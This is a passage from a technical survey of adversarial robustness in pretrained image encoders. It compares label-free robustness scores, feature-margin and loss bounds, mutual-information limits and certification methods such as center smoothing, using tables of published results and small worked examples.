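These scores all stay the same when every feature is multiplied by the same factor, but not when one feature is multiplied by more than another. In the better encoder from the two-feature example, cats are at (1, 0.5) and dogs at (−1, −0.5). An attacker who can shift the first feature by 0.2 and the second by 1 can move a cat to (0.8, −0.5), which is 1.02 from the clean cat and 1.8 from the dog. Multiplying the second feature by 10 and dividing the head's second weight by 10 changes no predictions, but it puts the clean cat at (1, 5), the dog at (−1, −5) and the attacked cat at (0.8, −5). The attacked cat is now about 10 from the clean cat and still 1.8 from the dog, so it has broken away, even though the encoder supports exactly the same linear classifiers as before.

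An evaluator could remove this dependence by first rescaling the features so that they vary equally in every direction across the dataset. But the rescaling also magnifies directions in which clean pictures hardly differ.

Those directions cause a separate difficulty for the breakaway risk. Write $v$ for the attack's shift and $w$ for the difference between the features of another picture and those of the original. The other picture is nearer exactly when

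$$v \cdot w > \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

If $v$ is at right angles to $w$, this never happens, however large $v$ is. An attack can therefore push features far into a region with no clean pictures without raising the breakaway risk. Something like this seems to happen in practice. In Petrov and Kwiatkowska's tests at a budget of 0.05, the median universal quantile after 30 steps was 99.9% for seven encoders, while their breakaway risk after 25 steps stayed below 0.5%. Different heads can classify features in such a region differently.

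### Seven encoders and no overall winner

All seven encoders use ResNet50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers. Six learned without labels, by different methods, and the seventh is a supervised network with its output layer removed. Petrov and Kwiatkowska attacked 1,000 pictures, or 1,000 pairs of pictures, from PASS, a dataset of images without people. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on pictures of cats and dogs, which uses a classifier head.

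| Encoder | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Median adversarial margin | Impersonation after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet50 | 0.120% | 92.5% | −18.6% | 89.9% |
| PixPro | 0.190% | 39.6% | 4.1% | 86.7% |
| AMDIM | 0.414% | 34.3% | 2.7% | 91.0% |
| SimCLRv2 | 0.039% | 45.6% | 1.2% | 88.6% |
| SimSiam | 0.146% | 40.7% | 1.6% | 80.6% |
| MOCO, non-semantic negatives | 0.211% | 93.5% | −27.2% | 85.6% |
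| MOCOv2 | 0.254% | 91.8% | −16.5% | 76.4% |

AMDIM has the lowest overlap risk and the highest breakaway risk, more than ten times that of SimCLRv2. PixPro best resists short untargeted attacks, with a universal quantile of 14% after five steps, compared with 81% for AMDIM. Petrov and Kwiatkowska conclude that no standard encoder is the most robust, and they recommend reporting several measures together.

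Some of these differences depend on how long the attack ran. After 50 steps the universal quantile was 99.9% for every encoder, so it no longer distinguished between them. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 0% or 0.1% throughout, too low to be much use for comparing standard encoders.

The step size also casts doubt on the PASS scores. Each step changed a colour value by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a quarter of one level out of 255. With a budget of 0.05, a value needs 100 steps to cross the allowed range, but the overlap attack took only 10. (The 20 steps used by Kowalczuk and colleagues could cross their range twice.) According to Liu and colleagues, a sound measure must never make an encoder look more robust when more kinds of change are allowed. The targeted results break this rule. For all seven encoders, doubling the budget from 0.05 to 0.10 left more of the distance to the target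 after 50 steps (21.9% instead of 20.5% for MOCOv2). A larger budget permits every change a smaller one does, so the attack at 0.10 cannot have found the best changes. Most likely it started from stronger noise and ran out of steps.

### Label-free training and the impersonation test

Petrov and Kwiatkowska also used the attacks for adversarial training. They trained MOCOv2, which learns to give two altered copies of the same image similar features, for 10 more epochs with attacked copies added. They made three versions, one with the targeted attack, one with the untargeted attack, and one with an attack that raises MOCOv2's own training loss over a whole batch. They then did the same with MOCOv3, which uses a vision transformer.

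To test whether better scores protect a classifier, they ran the impersonation attack on Assira, a set of 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. For each encoder, they fitted a linear head on ImageNet and kept only the pictures the head classified correctly. They paired cats with dogs and, without using the head, altered each picture until its features approached those of its partner. They then counted how often the head was fooled.

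| Encoder | Breakaway risk | Overlap risk | Impersonation, 3 steps | Impersonation, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOCOv2 | 0.254% | 91.8% | 34.2% | 76.4% |
| trained on targeted attacks | 0.049% | 0.0% | 18.9% | 76.2% |
| trained on untargeted attacks | 0.001% | 0.0% | 15.7% | 71.8% |
| trained on loss-based attacks | 0.000% | 0.0% | 15.2% | 71.9% |
| MOCOv3 | 0.230% | 62.8% | 21.0% | 90.2% |
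| trained on targeted attacks | 0.406% | 9.6% | 38.3% | 95.6% |
| trained on untargeted attacks | 0.401% | 5.7% | 29.7% | 95.4% |
| trained on loss-based attacks | 0.285% | 4.4% | 22.7% | 95.4% |

The training greatly improved MOCOv2's label-free scores. Overlap risk fell from 91.8% to zero in all three versions, and nearest-neighbour accuracy rose from 0% to between 17% and 64%. Clean ImageNet accuracy fell by 7 to 10 points. The choice of distance doesn't explain the gain, because cosine similarities also improved, as did the certified scores, which don't rely on an attack. However, impersonation after 50 steps fell only from 76.4% to between 71.8% and 76.2%.

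Petrov and Kwiatkowska reply that successful attacks on the retrained encoders make stronger and more meaningful changes to the image than attacks on standard MOCOv2, where the change resembles noise. A person checking the images could therefore notice the changes, which sometimes include features of the target animal. The researchers support this with example pictures but did not test it on human viewers.

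The size of the budget matters to this reply. The appendix gives a budget of 0.10 and 50 steps of 0.01 for the pictured impersonations. It lists no separate settings for the success rates, which presumably used the same ones. A budget of 0.10 lets each colour value move by about 25 levels out of 255, six times what RobustBench allows on ImageNet. But Petrov and Kwiatkowska require a budget small enough that an altered image is indistinguishable in meaning from the original. If viewers can see a dog appearing in the cat, the budget breaks that requirement, and the 72–76% success rates overstate how often an *imperceptible* attack would succeed. The reply is fair but incomplete without a repeat of the test at a smaller budget, which the paper doesn't include.

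It also makes the contrast with the overlap risk less surprising. The overlap attack used half the budget and took 10 steps, each a tenth as large, so after its random start it could change each value by only 0.01. Training cut impersonation roughly in half when the attacker took 3 steps, but hardly reduced it when the attacker took 50. The label-free scores and the cat-and-dog test therefore agree for short attacks. More steps alone might not have brought the overlap back, though, because after 50 of the small steps the retrained versions still had 63% to 72% of the distance to the target remaining.

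MOCOv3's results are harder to explain. Its overlap risk fell from 62.8% to between 4.4% and 9.6%, but impersonation became easier at every number of steps reported, breakaway risk rose, and the changes to the images didn't look meaningful. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate may have been too low for the training to take full effect. That could explain a small improvement, but it doesn't obviously explain why some results got worse.

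*On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) also uses label-free training, but changes what the encoder must preserve. It applies the training to networks that turn an image into a sequence of codes for other models to use. The training pulls the features of attacked images towards those that the original network gave, so that the new network can replace the original in existing systems.

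### Can a label-free score predict failure on a task?

Even an exact overlap score would measure something different from the impersonation test. In the earlier example, a cat is at 0 on a line and a dog is at 1. If the attacker can move each by up to 0.4, the cat can reach 0.4 and the dog 0.6, so their ranges don't overlap. A head with its boundary at 0.5 classifies both correctly under every attack, but a head with its boundary at 0.3 can be made to misclassify the cat, even though both heads classify the clean pictures correctly.

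True overlap between pictures with different labels is therefore a representation failure. If two pictures don't overlap, a good boundary between them exists, but the head in use may not have it, since one head must also separate all the other pairs. So some of the successful impersonations on retrained MOCOv2 could be head failures, but the budgets don't match, so there is no way to work out how many.

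Results for the standard encoders confirm that the scores are poor predictors, at least against strong attacks. AMDIM has the lowest overlap risk of the seven but the highest impersonation rate after 50 steps, while MOCOv2 has an overlap risk above 90% and the lowest impersonation rate. The rank correlation between overlap risk and impersonation rate across all seven is about −0.3, whereas a useful predictor would give a clearly positive one. After 3 steps the correlation is about 0.5, which again suggests that the overlap score mostly reflects resistance to short attacks. Seven encoders are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two tests used different pictures.

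Even within one encoder, the size of a shift does not determine the damage. In Pulfer and colleagues' layer experiment, attacks on the first and seventh layers of DINOv2 both left the class token with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to its clean value, but classification accuracy was 64.5% under one attack and 82.4% under the other.

Liu and colleagues reach a more hopeful result, but for ordinary edits. They apply nine kinds of change, such as JPEG compression, blur and altered brightness, to images given to six encoders from the CLIP and DINOv2 families. Their new score, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the features of all the edited versions of an image. It is better than a score that compares features in pairs when the features spread out in several directions. For three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another, the ball has radius 1, the worst possible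 score, while the cosine-based score is only 0.75. Average classification accuracy and depth-estimation error are roughly linear functions of such scores, so a simple regression can predict them.

Extending that regression from blur to attacks would be risky. A linear head ignores most directions in feature space, so two equally large shifts can have very different effects on the task. An attacker can choose a shift's direction to cause harm or avoid it, while blur is applied without regard to the encoder.

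Evidence on newer encoders has the same limitation. Published representation attacks on DINOv3 seem to be rare, and recent robustness work still often uses its predecessor, DINOv2. For example, *Dithering Defense* (2026), which covers several tasks, uses DINOv2 ViT-S/14 as its main encoder. The evidence on DINOv3 mostly concerns ordinary image changes. *The Constant Eye* (2026) shows that its features of a driving scene stay consistent when the scene's appearance changes, and *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that a detector built on it still performs well under compression, downscaling, noise and blur. DINOv2 also does well on such tests. Pulfer and colleagues found that a head on the small DINOv2 encoder kept 95.8% accuracy after JPEG compression and 94.5% after blurring, but only 0.1% after the attack on the encoder's patch tokens.

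## What can be proved about the encoder and the head separately?

Label-free scores compare a feature shift with the distances between pictures, and they predicted failures on a task poorly. A linear head allows a better comparison, between the shift and the distance from a picture's features to the nearest decision boundary. The boundaries are flat, so anyone who has the head can compute this distance. If no attack within the budget moves the features that far, none changes the label. Nern and colleagues proved this, along with a second result about the loss.

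### The feature margin

Suppose the model gives picture $x$ the label $y$. Write $W_j$ for the row of $W$ that produces the score $f_j$ of class $j$, and $v = g(x+\delta) - g(x)$ for the feature shift that an attack causes. After the attack, class $y$ leads class $j$ by

$$(f_y - f_j) + (W_y - W_j)\cdot v \;\ge\; (f_y - f_j) - \|W_y - W_j\|_2\,\|v\|_2.$$

The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, by which a dot product is never larger in size than the product of the two lengths. The right-hand side is positive for every rival class, so the label can't change, as long as

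$$\|v\|_2 \;<\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{|f_y - f_j|}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}.$$

The right side is the *feature margin*, the distance from the clean features to the nearest boundary. It depends on the head and the clean picture but not on the attack, while the left side depends only on the encoder and the attack.

Raw feature distances have no natural unit, but the choice of unit doesn't affect this comparison. Multiplying all features by 10 and dividing $W$ by 10 makes both sides ten times larger. Multiplying $W$ alone by 1,000 could stall PGD, but it leaves the margin unchanged.

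With the better encoder in the two-feature example, a cat was at (1, 0.5), and the attacker could shift the first feature by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 1. The largest shift is therefore $\sqrt{0.2^2 + 1^2}$, or about 1.02.

| Head | Feature margin | Margin exceeds 1.02? | Actually robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | no | yes |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | no | no |
| (1, 1) | 1.06 | yes | yes |

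The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since head (1, 0) fails it even though no attack can fool that head. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound covers the case where the shift points straight at the boundary, but the largest shift here is almost entirely along the second feature, which has zero weight in this head. For a head $(a, b)$ with positive $a$, the condition holds when $b$ is between about $0.04a$ and $1.2a$, while the head is robust when $b$ is between about $-0.53a$ and $1.6a$. Measured by angle, 56% of the robust heads meet the condition.

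The condition is inexact because it treats the set of feature values the attacker can reach as a ball. A change of coordinates sometimes fixes this. Here, dividing the second feature by 5 and multiplying the head's second weight by 5 leaves every prediction unchanged. The attacker can then shift each feature by up to 0.2, so the largest combined shift is 0.28. The margins become 1, 0.1 and 0.29, and the condition gives the correct result for all three heads. On a real encoder, an evaluator would first have to find the directions in which attacks move the features most.

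### How many real images meet the condition

Nern and colleagues checked the earlier condition on linear heads for three tasks on each of two adversarially trained encoders. They ran one 20-step PGD attack on the task loss and another on the feature distance.

| Encoder trained on | Task | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Images meeting the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
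| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 8/255 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 8/255 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 1/255 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 1/255 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every image that met the condition also survived the task attack. But most of the images that survived did not meet it. From CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, the condition accounts for fewer than a third of the robust images, and even in the best case, from ImageNet to Intel Image, for about two thirds. (An appendix gives 11.3%, 4.6% and 27.1% for the first three rows at the same budget, so the exact shares are uncertain by a few points.)

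The attack budgets differ between the two encoders. The ImageNet encoder takes pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, so Nern and colleagues had to enlarge the small CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST pictures, which produces blocks of identical pixels. They reduced this encoder's budget for that reason. Its good result on Intel Image therefore doesn't show that it is the more robust of the two. Its collapse on Fashion-MNIST is more striking because the attack had only an eighth of the budget used on the other encoder.

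Images that meet the condition should remain robust under somewhat larger perturbations, and Nern and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-100 encoder. At a budget of 16/255, 18.4% of CIFAR-10 images were still robust, more than the 11.3% that met the condition at 8/255. They take this as a sign that most of those 11.3% remain robust at the doubled budget. That is plausible, but the two percentages alone don't show that the same images are in both groups.

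The more serious difficulty is the feature shift. The theorem needs the largest shift that any change within the budget can cause, but PGD supplies only the largest one it found. In the one-number encoder $g(x) = x^2$ described earlier, an attack with an unlucky start found a shift of 0.09 when the true maximum was 0.11. A head with a margin of 0.10 would have passed the check, and an attacker could still have fooled it. Attacks on an encoder before transfer therefore can't yield guarantees for later tasks, although Nern and colleagues suggest they could, because an attack gives a lower limit on the shift and a guarantee needs an upper one. For the same reason, 13.4% overestimates the share of images that meet the condition, by an unknown amount.

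### A limit on the rise in loss

The other theorem concerns averages over a dataset. It applies to any loss that changes by at most $C$ times the change in the scores. For softmax cross-entropy $C$ is 2, with the change in the scores measured by whichever score moves most. The score of class $i$ moves by at most $\|W_i\|_2$ times the length of the feature shift, again by Cauchy-Schwarz. Averaging over $n$ pictures gives

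$$\text{average rise in loss} \;\le\; 2\,\max_i \|W_i\|_2 \;\times\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\, \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \|g(x_k+\delta) - g(x_k)\|_2.$$

The last factor is the adversarial sensitivity score, which depends on the encoder, the pictures and the budget, but not on the head or the labels. The theorem adds a term for sampling error to extend the result from these pictures to the population they came from. With 10,000 independent pictures and 95% confidence, this term is about 0.014 times the largest value the loss can take.

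The limit depends on the head only through the size of its weights, which is a serious restriction. In the two-feature example, suppose the "cat" row contains each of the head's weights halved, and the "dog" row contains the same numbers with a minus sign. Heads (1, 0) and (0, 1) then have equally long rows, so the theorem gives both the same limit on the rise in loss, 1.02. The loss actually rises by 0.06 for (1, 0), which no attack fools, and by 0.5 for (0, 1), which misclassifies every picture under attack.

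The measured results show how loose the theorem's bound is. The fifth column of the table gives the product on the right-hand side of the bound, and the last column repeats the measurement for heads trained with a penalty on large weights.

| Encoder | Task | Sensitivity score | Longest row of $W$ | Limit on the rise | Measured rise | Rise with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 4.4 | 8.6 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
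| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 4.6 | 19 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 3.1 | 6.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 60 | 4.14 | 3.57 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 2.0 | 213 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 2.75 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The limit is between 12 and 55 times the measured rise in loss, so it is nearly useless for predicting how much the loss will rise. The true limits are even higher, because the scores come from an attack.

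The score is more informative for comparing two sets of pictures on one encoder, where its lack of a unit doesn't matter. The ImageNet encoder scores 1.27 on ImageNet itself and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, about 42 times higher, and this difference could be measured before anyone had trained a head. Nern and colleagues recommend this use. They suggest that an evaluator can expect robustness to carry over to a linear head if the score on unlabelled pictures from the new task is about as small as on the pretraining pictures, but not if it is much higher. The large differences in their data fit this rule, but the data cover only two encoders and three tasks. Small differences seem to mean little. On the CIFAR-100 encoder, the score for Fashion-MNIST is double that for CIFAR-10, but the loss rose by nearly the same amount for both.

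One score covers every task that uses the same pictures, including tasks without classes. Nern and colleagues showed this by training small networks to read the orientation of a simple shape from a drawing, then fitting heads on the frozen features for scale, orientation and both position coordinates. With a budget of 16/255 in the maximum norm, the score was 2.29 after adversarial training, 23.8 after ordinary training and 29.25 for a network with random weights. The limit held for all four quantities on all three networks. However, under a Euclidean budget the ordinary network scored 3.15 and the random one 1.69, so the ranking of those two depends on the norm.

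### Why a smaller loss gap need not mean a more robust model

For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, the weight penalty cut the rise in loss from 0.74 to 0.46. The encoder was frozen and its score stayed at 0.98, so the whole improvement must come from the head. Nern and colleagues present this as support for regularising the head when robustness matters.

Smaller scores alone could produce the same result, though. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one's score leads by 2 on a clean picture and trails by 1 under attack. The cross-entropy rises from 0.13 to 1.31, a gap of 1.19. Halving every weight reduces the lead to 1 and the deficit to 0.5, so the cross-entropy rises from 0.31 to 0.97, a gap of only 0.66. The gap is 44% smaller, but the attack still succeeds, and the feature margin and the labels are unchanged.

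The measured figures look much like this. The longest row of $W$ shrank by about half, from 4.4 to 2.1, and the gap shrank by 38%. Relative to the size of the weights, the loss rose slightly more with the penalty than without it (0.11 against 0.08). The penalty may also have turned the boundaries in a better direction, but showing that would require comparing the two heads' robust accuracy or feature margins rather than their losses.

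An encoder can get a perfect sensitivity score by ignoring its input. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) gives the example of a text encoder that maps every text to the same vector, which makes it perfectly stable but useless. The paper proposes measuring both the largest squared shift in the vector over a fixed list of edits that keep the meaning, such as synonyms, and the smallest squared shift over a list of edits that change it, such as a negation. An encoder passes on a given text if the second exceeds the first. Because the lists are finite, an evaluator can try every edit and find the true maximum, which is impossible for the pixels of an image, but the result covers only the edits on the lists.

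### Limits that apply to every head

Both of Nern's theorems are about a particular $W$, so neither can establish a representation failure, which requires ruling out every allowed head. The simplest way to do this is to find two pictures with different labels that an attacker can give identical features. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (Zhu, Zhang and Evans, 2020) generalised this idea from pairs of pictures to whole distributions.

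Mutual information, written $I(X; Z)$, measures how much knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent. Let $X$ be a random picture and $Z = g(X)$ its features. The attacker may replace $X$ by an altered $X'$, moving each picture by at most $\epsilon$, and wants the features to carry as little information about the picture as possible. The *representation vulnerability* is the greatest loss of information that the attacker can cause:

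$$\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g) = \sup_{X'} \big[ I(X; g(X)) - I(X'; g(X')) \big].$$

It involves no labels, and rescaling the features doesn't affect it. If all $K$ classes are equally common, then every head, linear or not, satisfies

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{I(X; g(X)) - \mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g) + \log 2}{\log K}.$$

The first two terms in the numerator together are the information that remains under the worst attack. If little remains, no head can be robust, whatever its size or training.

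The term $\log 2$ makes the limit weak when there are few classes. With ten classes and no information left, the formula still allows an accuracy of $\log 2/\log 10$, or 30%, although a head could only guess and get 10%. With two classes it always allows 100%. It therefore gives no useful limit for the worse of the two cat-and-dog encoders, even though a line of algebra had already ruled out every linear head of the allowed form for that encoder. A robust head may also not exist even when plenty of information remains, because that information may be about the background rather than the animal.

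Zhu and colleagues computed the limit for several CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255, treating the ten output scores as the representation. Ordinary models had close to zero remaining information and close to zero robust accuracy, while their limit was about 30%. Adversarially trained models had about 50% robust accuracy, with limits of about 75%. The highest remaining information, 1.08 for a DenseNet121, gives a limit of 77.0%. Zhu and colleagues call the limit reasonably tight.

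These percentages are estimates, not proofs, because nobody can compute mutual information exactly for a network like this. Zhu and colleagues train a second network to estimate it and use PGD to look for the worst $X'$. A weak attack leaves too much information, which makes the limit too generous. The estimator may find too little, which makes the limit too strict, and the estimates for clean pictures suggest that it does. They were at most 1.75, but an encoder without randomness gives each picture one feature vector, so the mutual information for 10,000 pictures with different features is $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2.

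The idea works better as a guide to training. Zhu and colleagues trained a small encoder, without labels, to keep as much information as possible under attack, then looked for the best head. With an adversarially trained two-layer head, the encoder reached 31.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An encoder trained for ordinary mutual information reached 15.1% with the same kind of head, and its clean accuracy fell from 58.8% to 29.8%. The heads had the same form and training, so the difference comes from the encoders.

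### When does a head inherit robustness?

A developer would much prefer a positive result, that a robust encoder makes ordinary heads robust, because adversarial training is slow. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, quote 20 hours against one hour of clean training for a common network on CIFAR-10. If heads inherit robustness, only the maker of the encoder has to do adversarial training.

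Xing and colleagues prove such a result for a simplified model. The data come from $d$ hidden features, of which only about $k$, a small fraction, are active in any one example. The network's input is a rotated and slightly noisy mixture of these features. The network has two layers, and each hidden node passes on its input only if it is strong enough. The attacker takes one gradient step of a fixed Euclidean length.

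In this setting, many networks come close to the lowest possible clean loss, and in most of them a hidden node responds to several features. When one of those features is active, the node switches on and the attacker can also act through the others. A network that comes close to the lowest adversarial loss must consist almost entirely of "purified" nodes, which respond to one feature each, so the attacker can act only through the active features. If all $d$ features have weight 1 and $k$ of them are active, the effect of the attack is proportional to $\sqrt{k}$ with purified nodes and can approach $\sqrt{d}$ with mixed nodes in the worst case. With 4 active features out of 100, these values are 2 and 10. Once pretraining has purified the nodes perfectly, a head trained only on clean data is also robust.

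It is doubtful how far this carries over to real encoders, which have many layers and nodes that no one expects to be perfectly pure. When Carletti, Terzi and Susto put a cleanly trained head on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it kept less than half of the original head's robust accuracy, so it inherited the encoder's robustness only partially at best. The theorem does offer an explanation of why clean training of the head is sometimes enough, which the two-feature example can't, because clean accuracy there gives no reason to prefer a robust head to a fragile one.

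*Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023) reaches a related conclusion by different methods, for linear models and multi-layer networks. Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar pictures similar features. If the contrastive loss under attack is low in pretraining, the average adversarial risk over later tasks is also low. That average can be low even if the encoder does badly on one task, as the ImageNet encoder did on Fashion-MNIST.

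### Joining an encoder certificate to a head certificate

A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters a model's output, including changes that no known attack would find. To build one from two parts, an evaluator needs an upper limit $r(\epsilon)$ on the feature shift, which concerns the encoder, and a feature-space radius $R_F$ within which the head always gives the same label. Then

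$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le r(\epsilon) \;\text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad r(\epsilon) < R_F \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{the label of } x \text{ cannot change.}$$

For a linear head, $R_F$ equals the feature margin, so Nern's condition already covers the head. For other heads, existing verification methods can compute a radius by treating the feature vector as the input.

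This form also shows when a better head could help. If two pictures with different labels have features a distance $D$ apart, no head can have a radius above $D/2$ at both. The cat and the dog in the example are 2.24 apart, so the largest radius a head can have at both is 1.12. The better encoder's largest shift is 1.02, which is below this limit, so a suitable head could make the certificate hold for both pictures. The worse encoder's largest shift is 1.80, so no head can.

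*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) proposes a cloud service based on this split. The provider keeps the encoder private, and the client owns only the head. The client requests the features of a picture, computes $R_F$ for its own head, and sends the picture and $R_F$ to the provider. The provider returns the largest input radius $R$ for which it can prove that no change to the picture shorter than $R$ shifts the features by $R_F$ or more.

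To find $R$, the provider searches by repeated halving, starting from the range 0 to 10. For each trial radius, a verification method called CROWN encloses every feature between two linear functions of the input. This gives a lowest possible change $L_i$ and a highest possible change $U_i$ for feature $i$, and hence

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \max(L_i^2, U_i^2)}.$$

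If the right-hand side is below $R_F$, the trial radius is safe and the search tries a larger one. Otherwise it tries a smaller one. In the two-feature example, the changes run from −0.2 to 0.2 and from −1 to 1, and the formula returns 1.02, the exact maximum. On a deep network the enclosures get looser with each layer, so $R$ may be far below the true radius.

The client needs two queries per test picture because it can add noise to the features on its own machine. Certifying the whole model by adding noise to the picture would take thousands of queries (10,000 in the paper's example) because each noisy copy must pass through the encoder.

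Qu and colleagues also changed the pretraining to make the encoder easier to certify. If the encoder is a chain of linear maps $T^1, \dots, T^n$, the feature shift is at most

$$\|T^1\|_s \,\|T^2\|_s \cdots \|T^n\|_s \;\|\delta\|_2,$$

where the spectral norm $\|T\|_s$ is the most that $T$ can stretch any vector. They added this product to the training loss as a penalty. The product is a crude limit, since 20 layers that each stretch by at most 1.5 give a factor of about 3,300, but a lower product still helps. For encoders pretrained on Tiny-ImageNet and heads trained on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the average certified radius was 0.011 with MoCo, an ordinary label-free method, and 0.275 with the penalty.

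Shrinking an encoder's features alone doesn't increase the radius, which is measured in pixel values, because the head's $R_F$ would shrink with them. The radius is a Euclidean length, so on a 32 by 32 pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.275 guarantees protection against a maximum-norm budget of only about 1.3/255.

The third encoder in that comparison, RoCL, had undergone adversarial training, but its average radius was 0.014, hardly better than MoCo's. The training probably made the encoder harder to attack without making it easier to verify. A large certified radius is strong evidence that an encoder is robust, but a small one may only reflect a loose certification method, so it can't establish a representation failure.

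### Certificates from random noise

Layer-by-layer methods have been hard to scale to ImageNet-sized networks. Randomised smoothing does not analyse individual layers, and *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) adapts it to models whose output is not a label. The method replaces the encoder with a smoothed version $\bar g$, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the picture many times, runs the encoder on each noisy copy, and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the feature vectors.

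Suppose a ball of radius $R$ around $\bar g(x)$ contains more than half of the noisy outputs for $x$, and also more than half of those for each altered picture $x'$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Then the smallest ball containing at least half of the outputs for $x'$ has radius at most $R$. The two balls' shares of the outputs for $x'$ add up to more than 100%, so the balls must share a point, and their centres are at most $2R$ apart.

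An evaluator can't test every $x'$, but a property of Gaussian noise makes that unnecessary. If a fixed region catches a share $p$ of the outputs for $x$, then for any $x'$ within a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ it still catches at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \epsilon/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. To keep half of the outputs at $\epsilon = \sigma$, the ball must catch 84% of them at $x$ itself, and at $\epsilon = 2\sigma$ about 98%. The evaluator measures the radius of that larger ball from samples, with a small allowance for sampling error.

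The smallest ball is itself hard to compute, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the lowest median distance to the others. This can double the radius and weakens the guarantee from $2R$ to $3\hat R$, where $\hat R$ is the measured radius. With a linear head on the smoothed features, and scores $\hat f$ computed from them, the complete certificate is

$$3\hat R \;<\; \min_{j \ne y} \frac{\hat f_y - \hat f_j}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2} \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \text{no change of length } \epsilon \text{ or less alters the label,}$$

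and in their experiments the encoder's part holds with 99% probability. If $\hat R$ is 0.3, for example, the smoothed features move by at most 0.9. Heads with margins of 1 and 1.06 are safe, and a head with a margin of 0.5 gets no certificate.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska applied center smoothing to pretrained encoders because gradient masking can mislead their attack-based scores. MOCOv2 with a linear head had three times higher certified accuracy after their label-free adversarial training. However, a smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed encoder, not the original that most developers deploy. The original can remain as fragile as before, and the smoothed version needs many passes through the network for each image.

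*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same two-part design to larger models and includes a variant that averages the features of noisy copies instead of taking the centre of a ball. If every feature vector has length 1, a short calculation shows that the average moves by at most about $0.8\,\epsilon/\sigma$. With a linear head, this gives a certified input radius of about $1.25\,\sigma$ times the feature margin, without any search. Averaging requires features of limited size, because one extreme output can shift the mean a long way but barely affects the centre of a ball.

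*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) uses 10,000 noisy copies of each picture to certify encoders as large as CLIP ViT-L/14, which was trained on pictures and their captions. It reports separate certificates for the features and for predictions on ImageNet. The feature certificate counts a picture as protected if the cosine similarity between its attacked and clean features is guaranteed to stay above 0.5. That allows the features to turn by up to 60 degrees, enough to cross many decision boundaries, so a high rate of protected pictures does not by itself ensure stable labels. For graphs, *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) certifies encoders without using labels and proves that the guarantee carries over to later tasks.

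### A certificate for the encoder alone

Wang and Liu (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, object that a radius measured through a trained head doesn't show whether the robustness comes from the encoder or the head. They propose a radius that needs no trained head. For a picture $x^+$ and an unrelated picture $x^-$, the encoder's radius is the largest change to $x^+$ under which its features always remain more similar, by cosine, to those of the original $x^+$ than to those of $x^-$.

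Existing verifiers can compute a lower limit on this radius, because the comparison amounts to a linear layer with the weights

$$\frac{g(x^+)}{\|g(x^+)\|_2} - \frac{g(x^-)}{\|g(x^-)\|_2}.$$

The altered picture stays closer to $x^+$ as long as the layer's output is positive. The method therefore uses a head, but the two pictures alone determine it. Averaging over many pairs gives a score for the encoder. Wang and Liu tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and added a probabilistic version in *RVCL* (2023).

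They also claim, using the statistics of extreme values, that the encoder's radius is an upper limit on the radius of a later task. The two-feature example shows that this doesn't hold for every head. Suppose the attacker can shift the first feature by $0.2t$ and the second by $t$, where $t$ is the budget. For the cat and the dog, the formula above gives a head in the direction (1, 0.5), whose worst score is $1.25 - 0.7t$, so it fails once $t$ reaches about 1.8. The head (1, 0) has a worst score of $1 - 0.2t$ and holds until $t$ reaches 5. The theorem must therefore depend on its statistical assumptions about the data and the heads. If the limit held for every head, a small encoder radius would prove a representation failure without any search through heads. Since it doesn't, an evaluator who finds a small radius still has to check whether some other head does better.

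## What does it show when both attacks are run on the same model?

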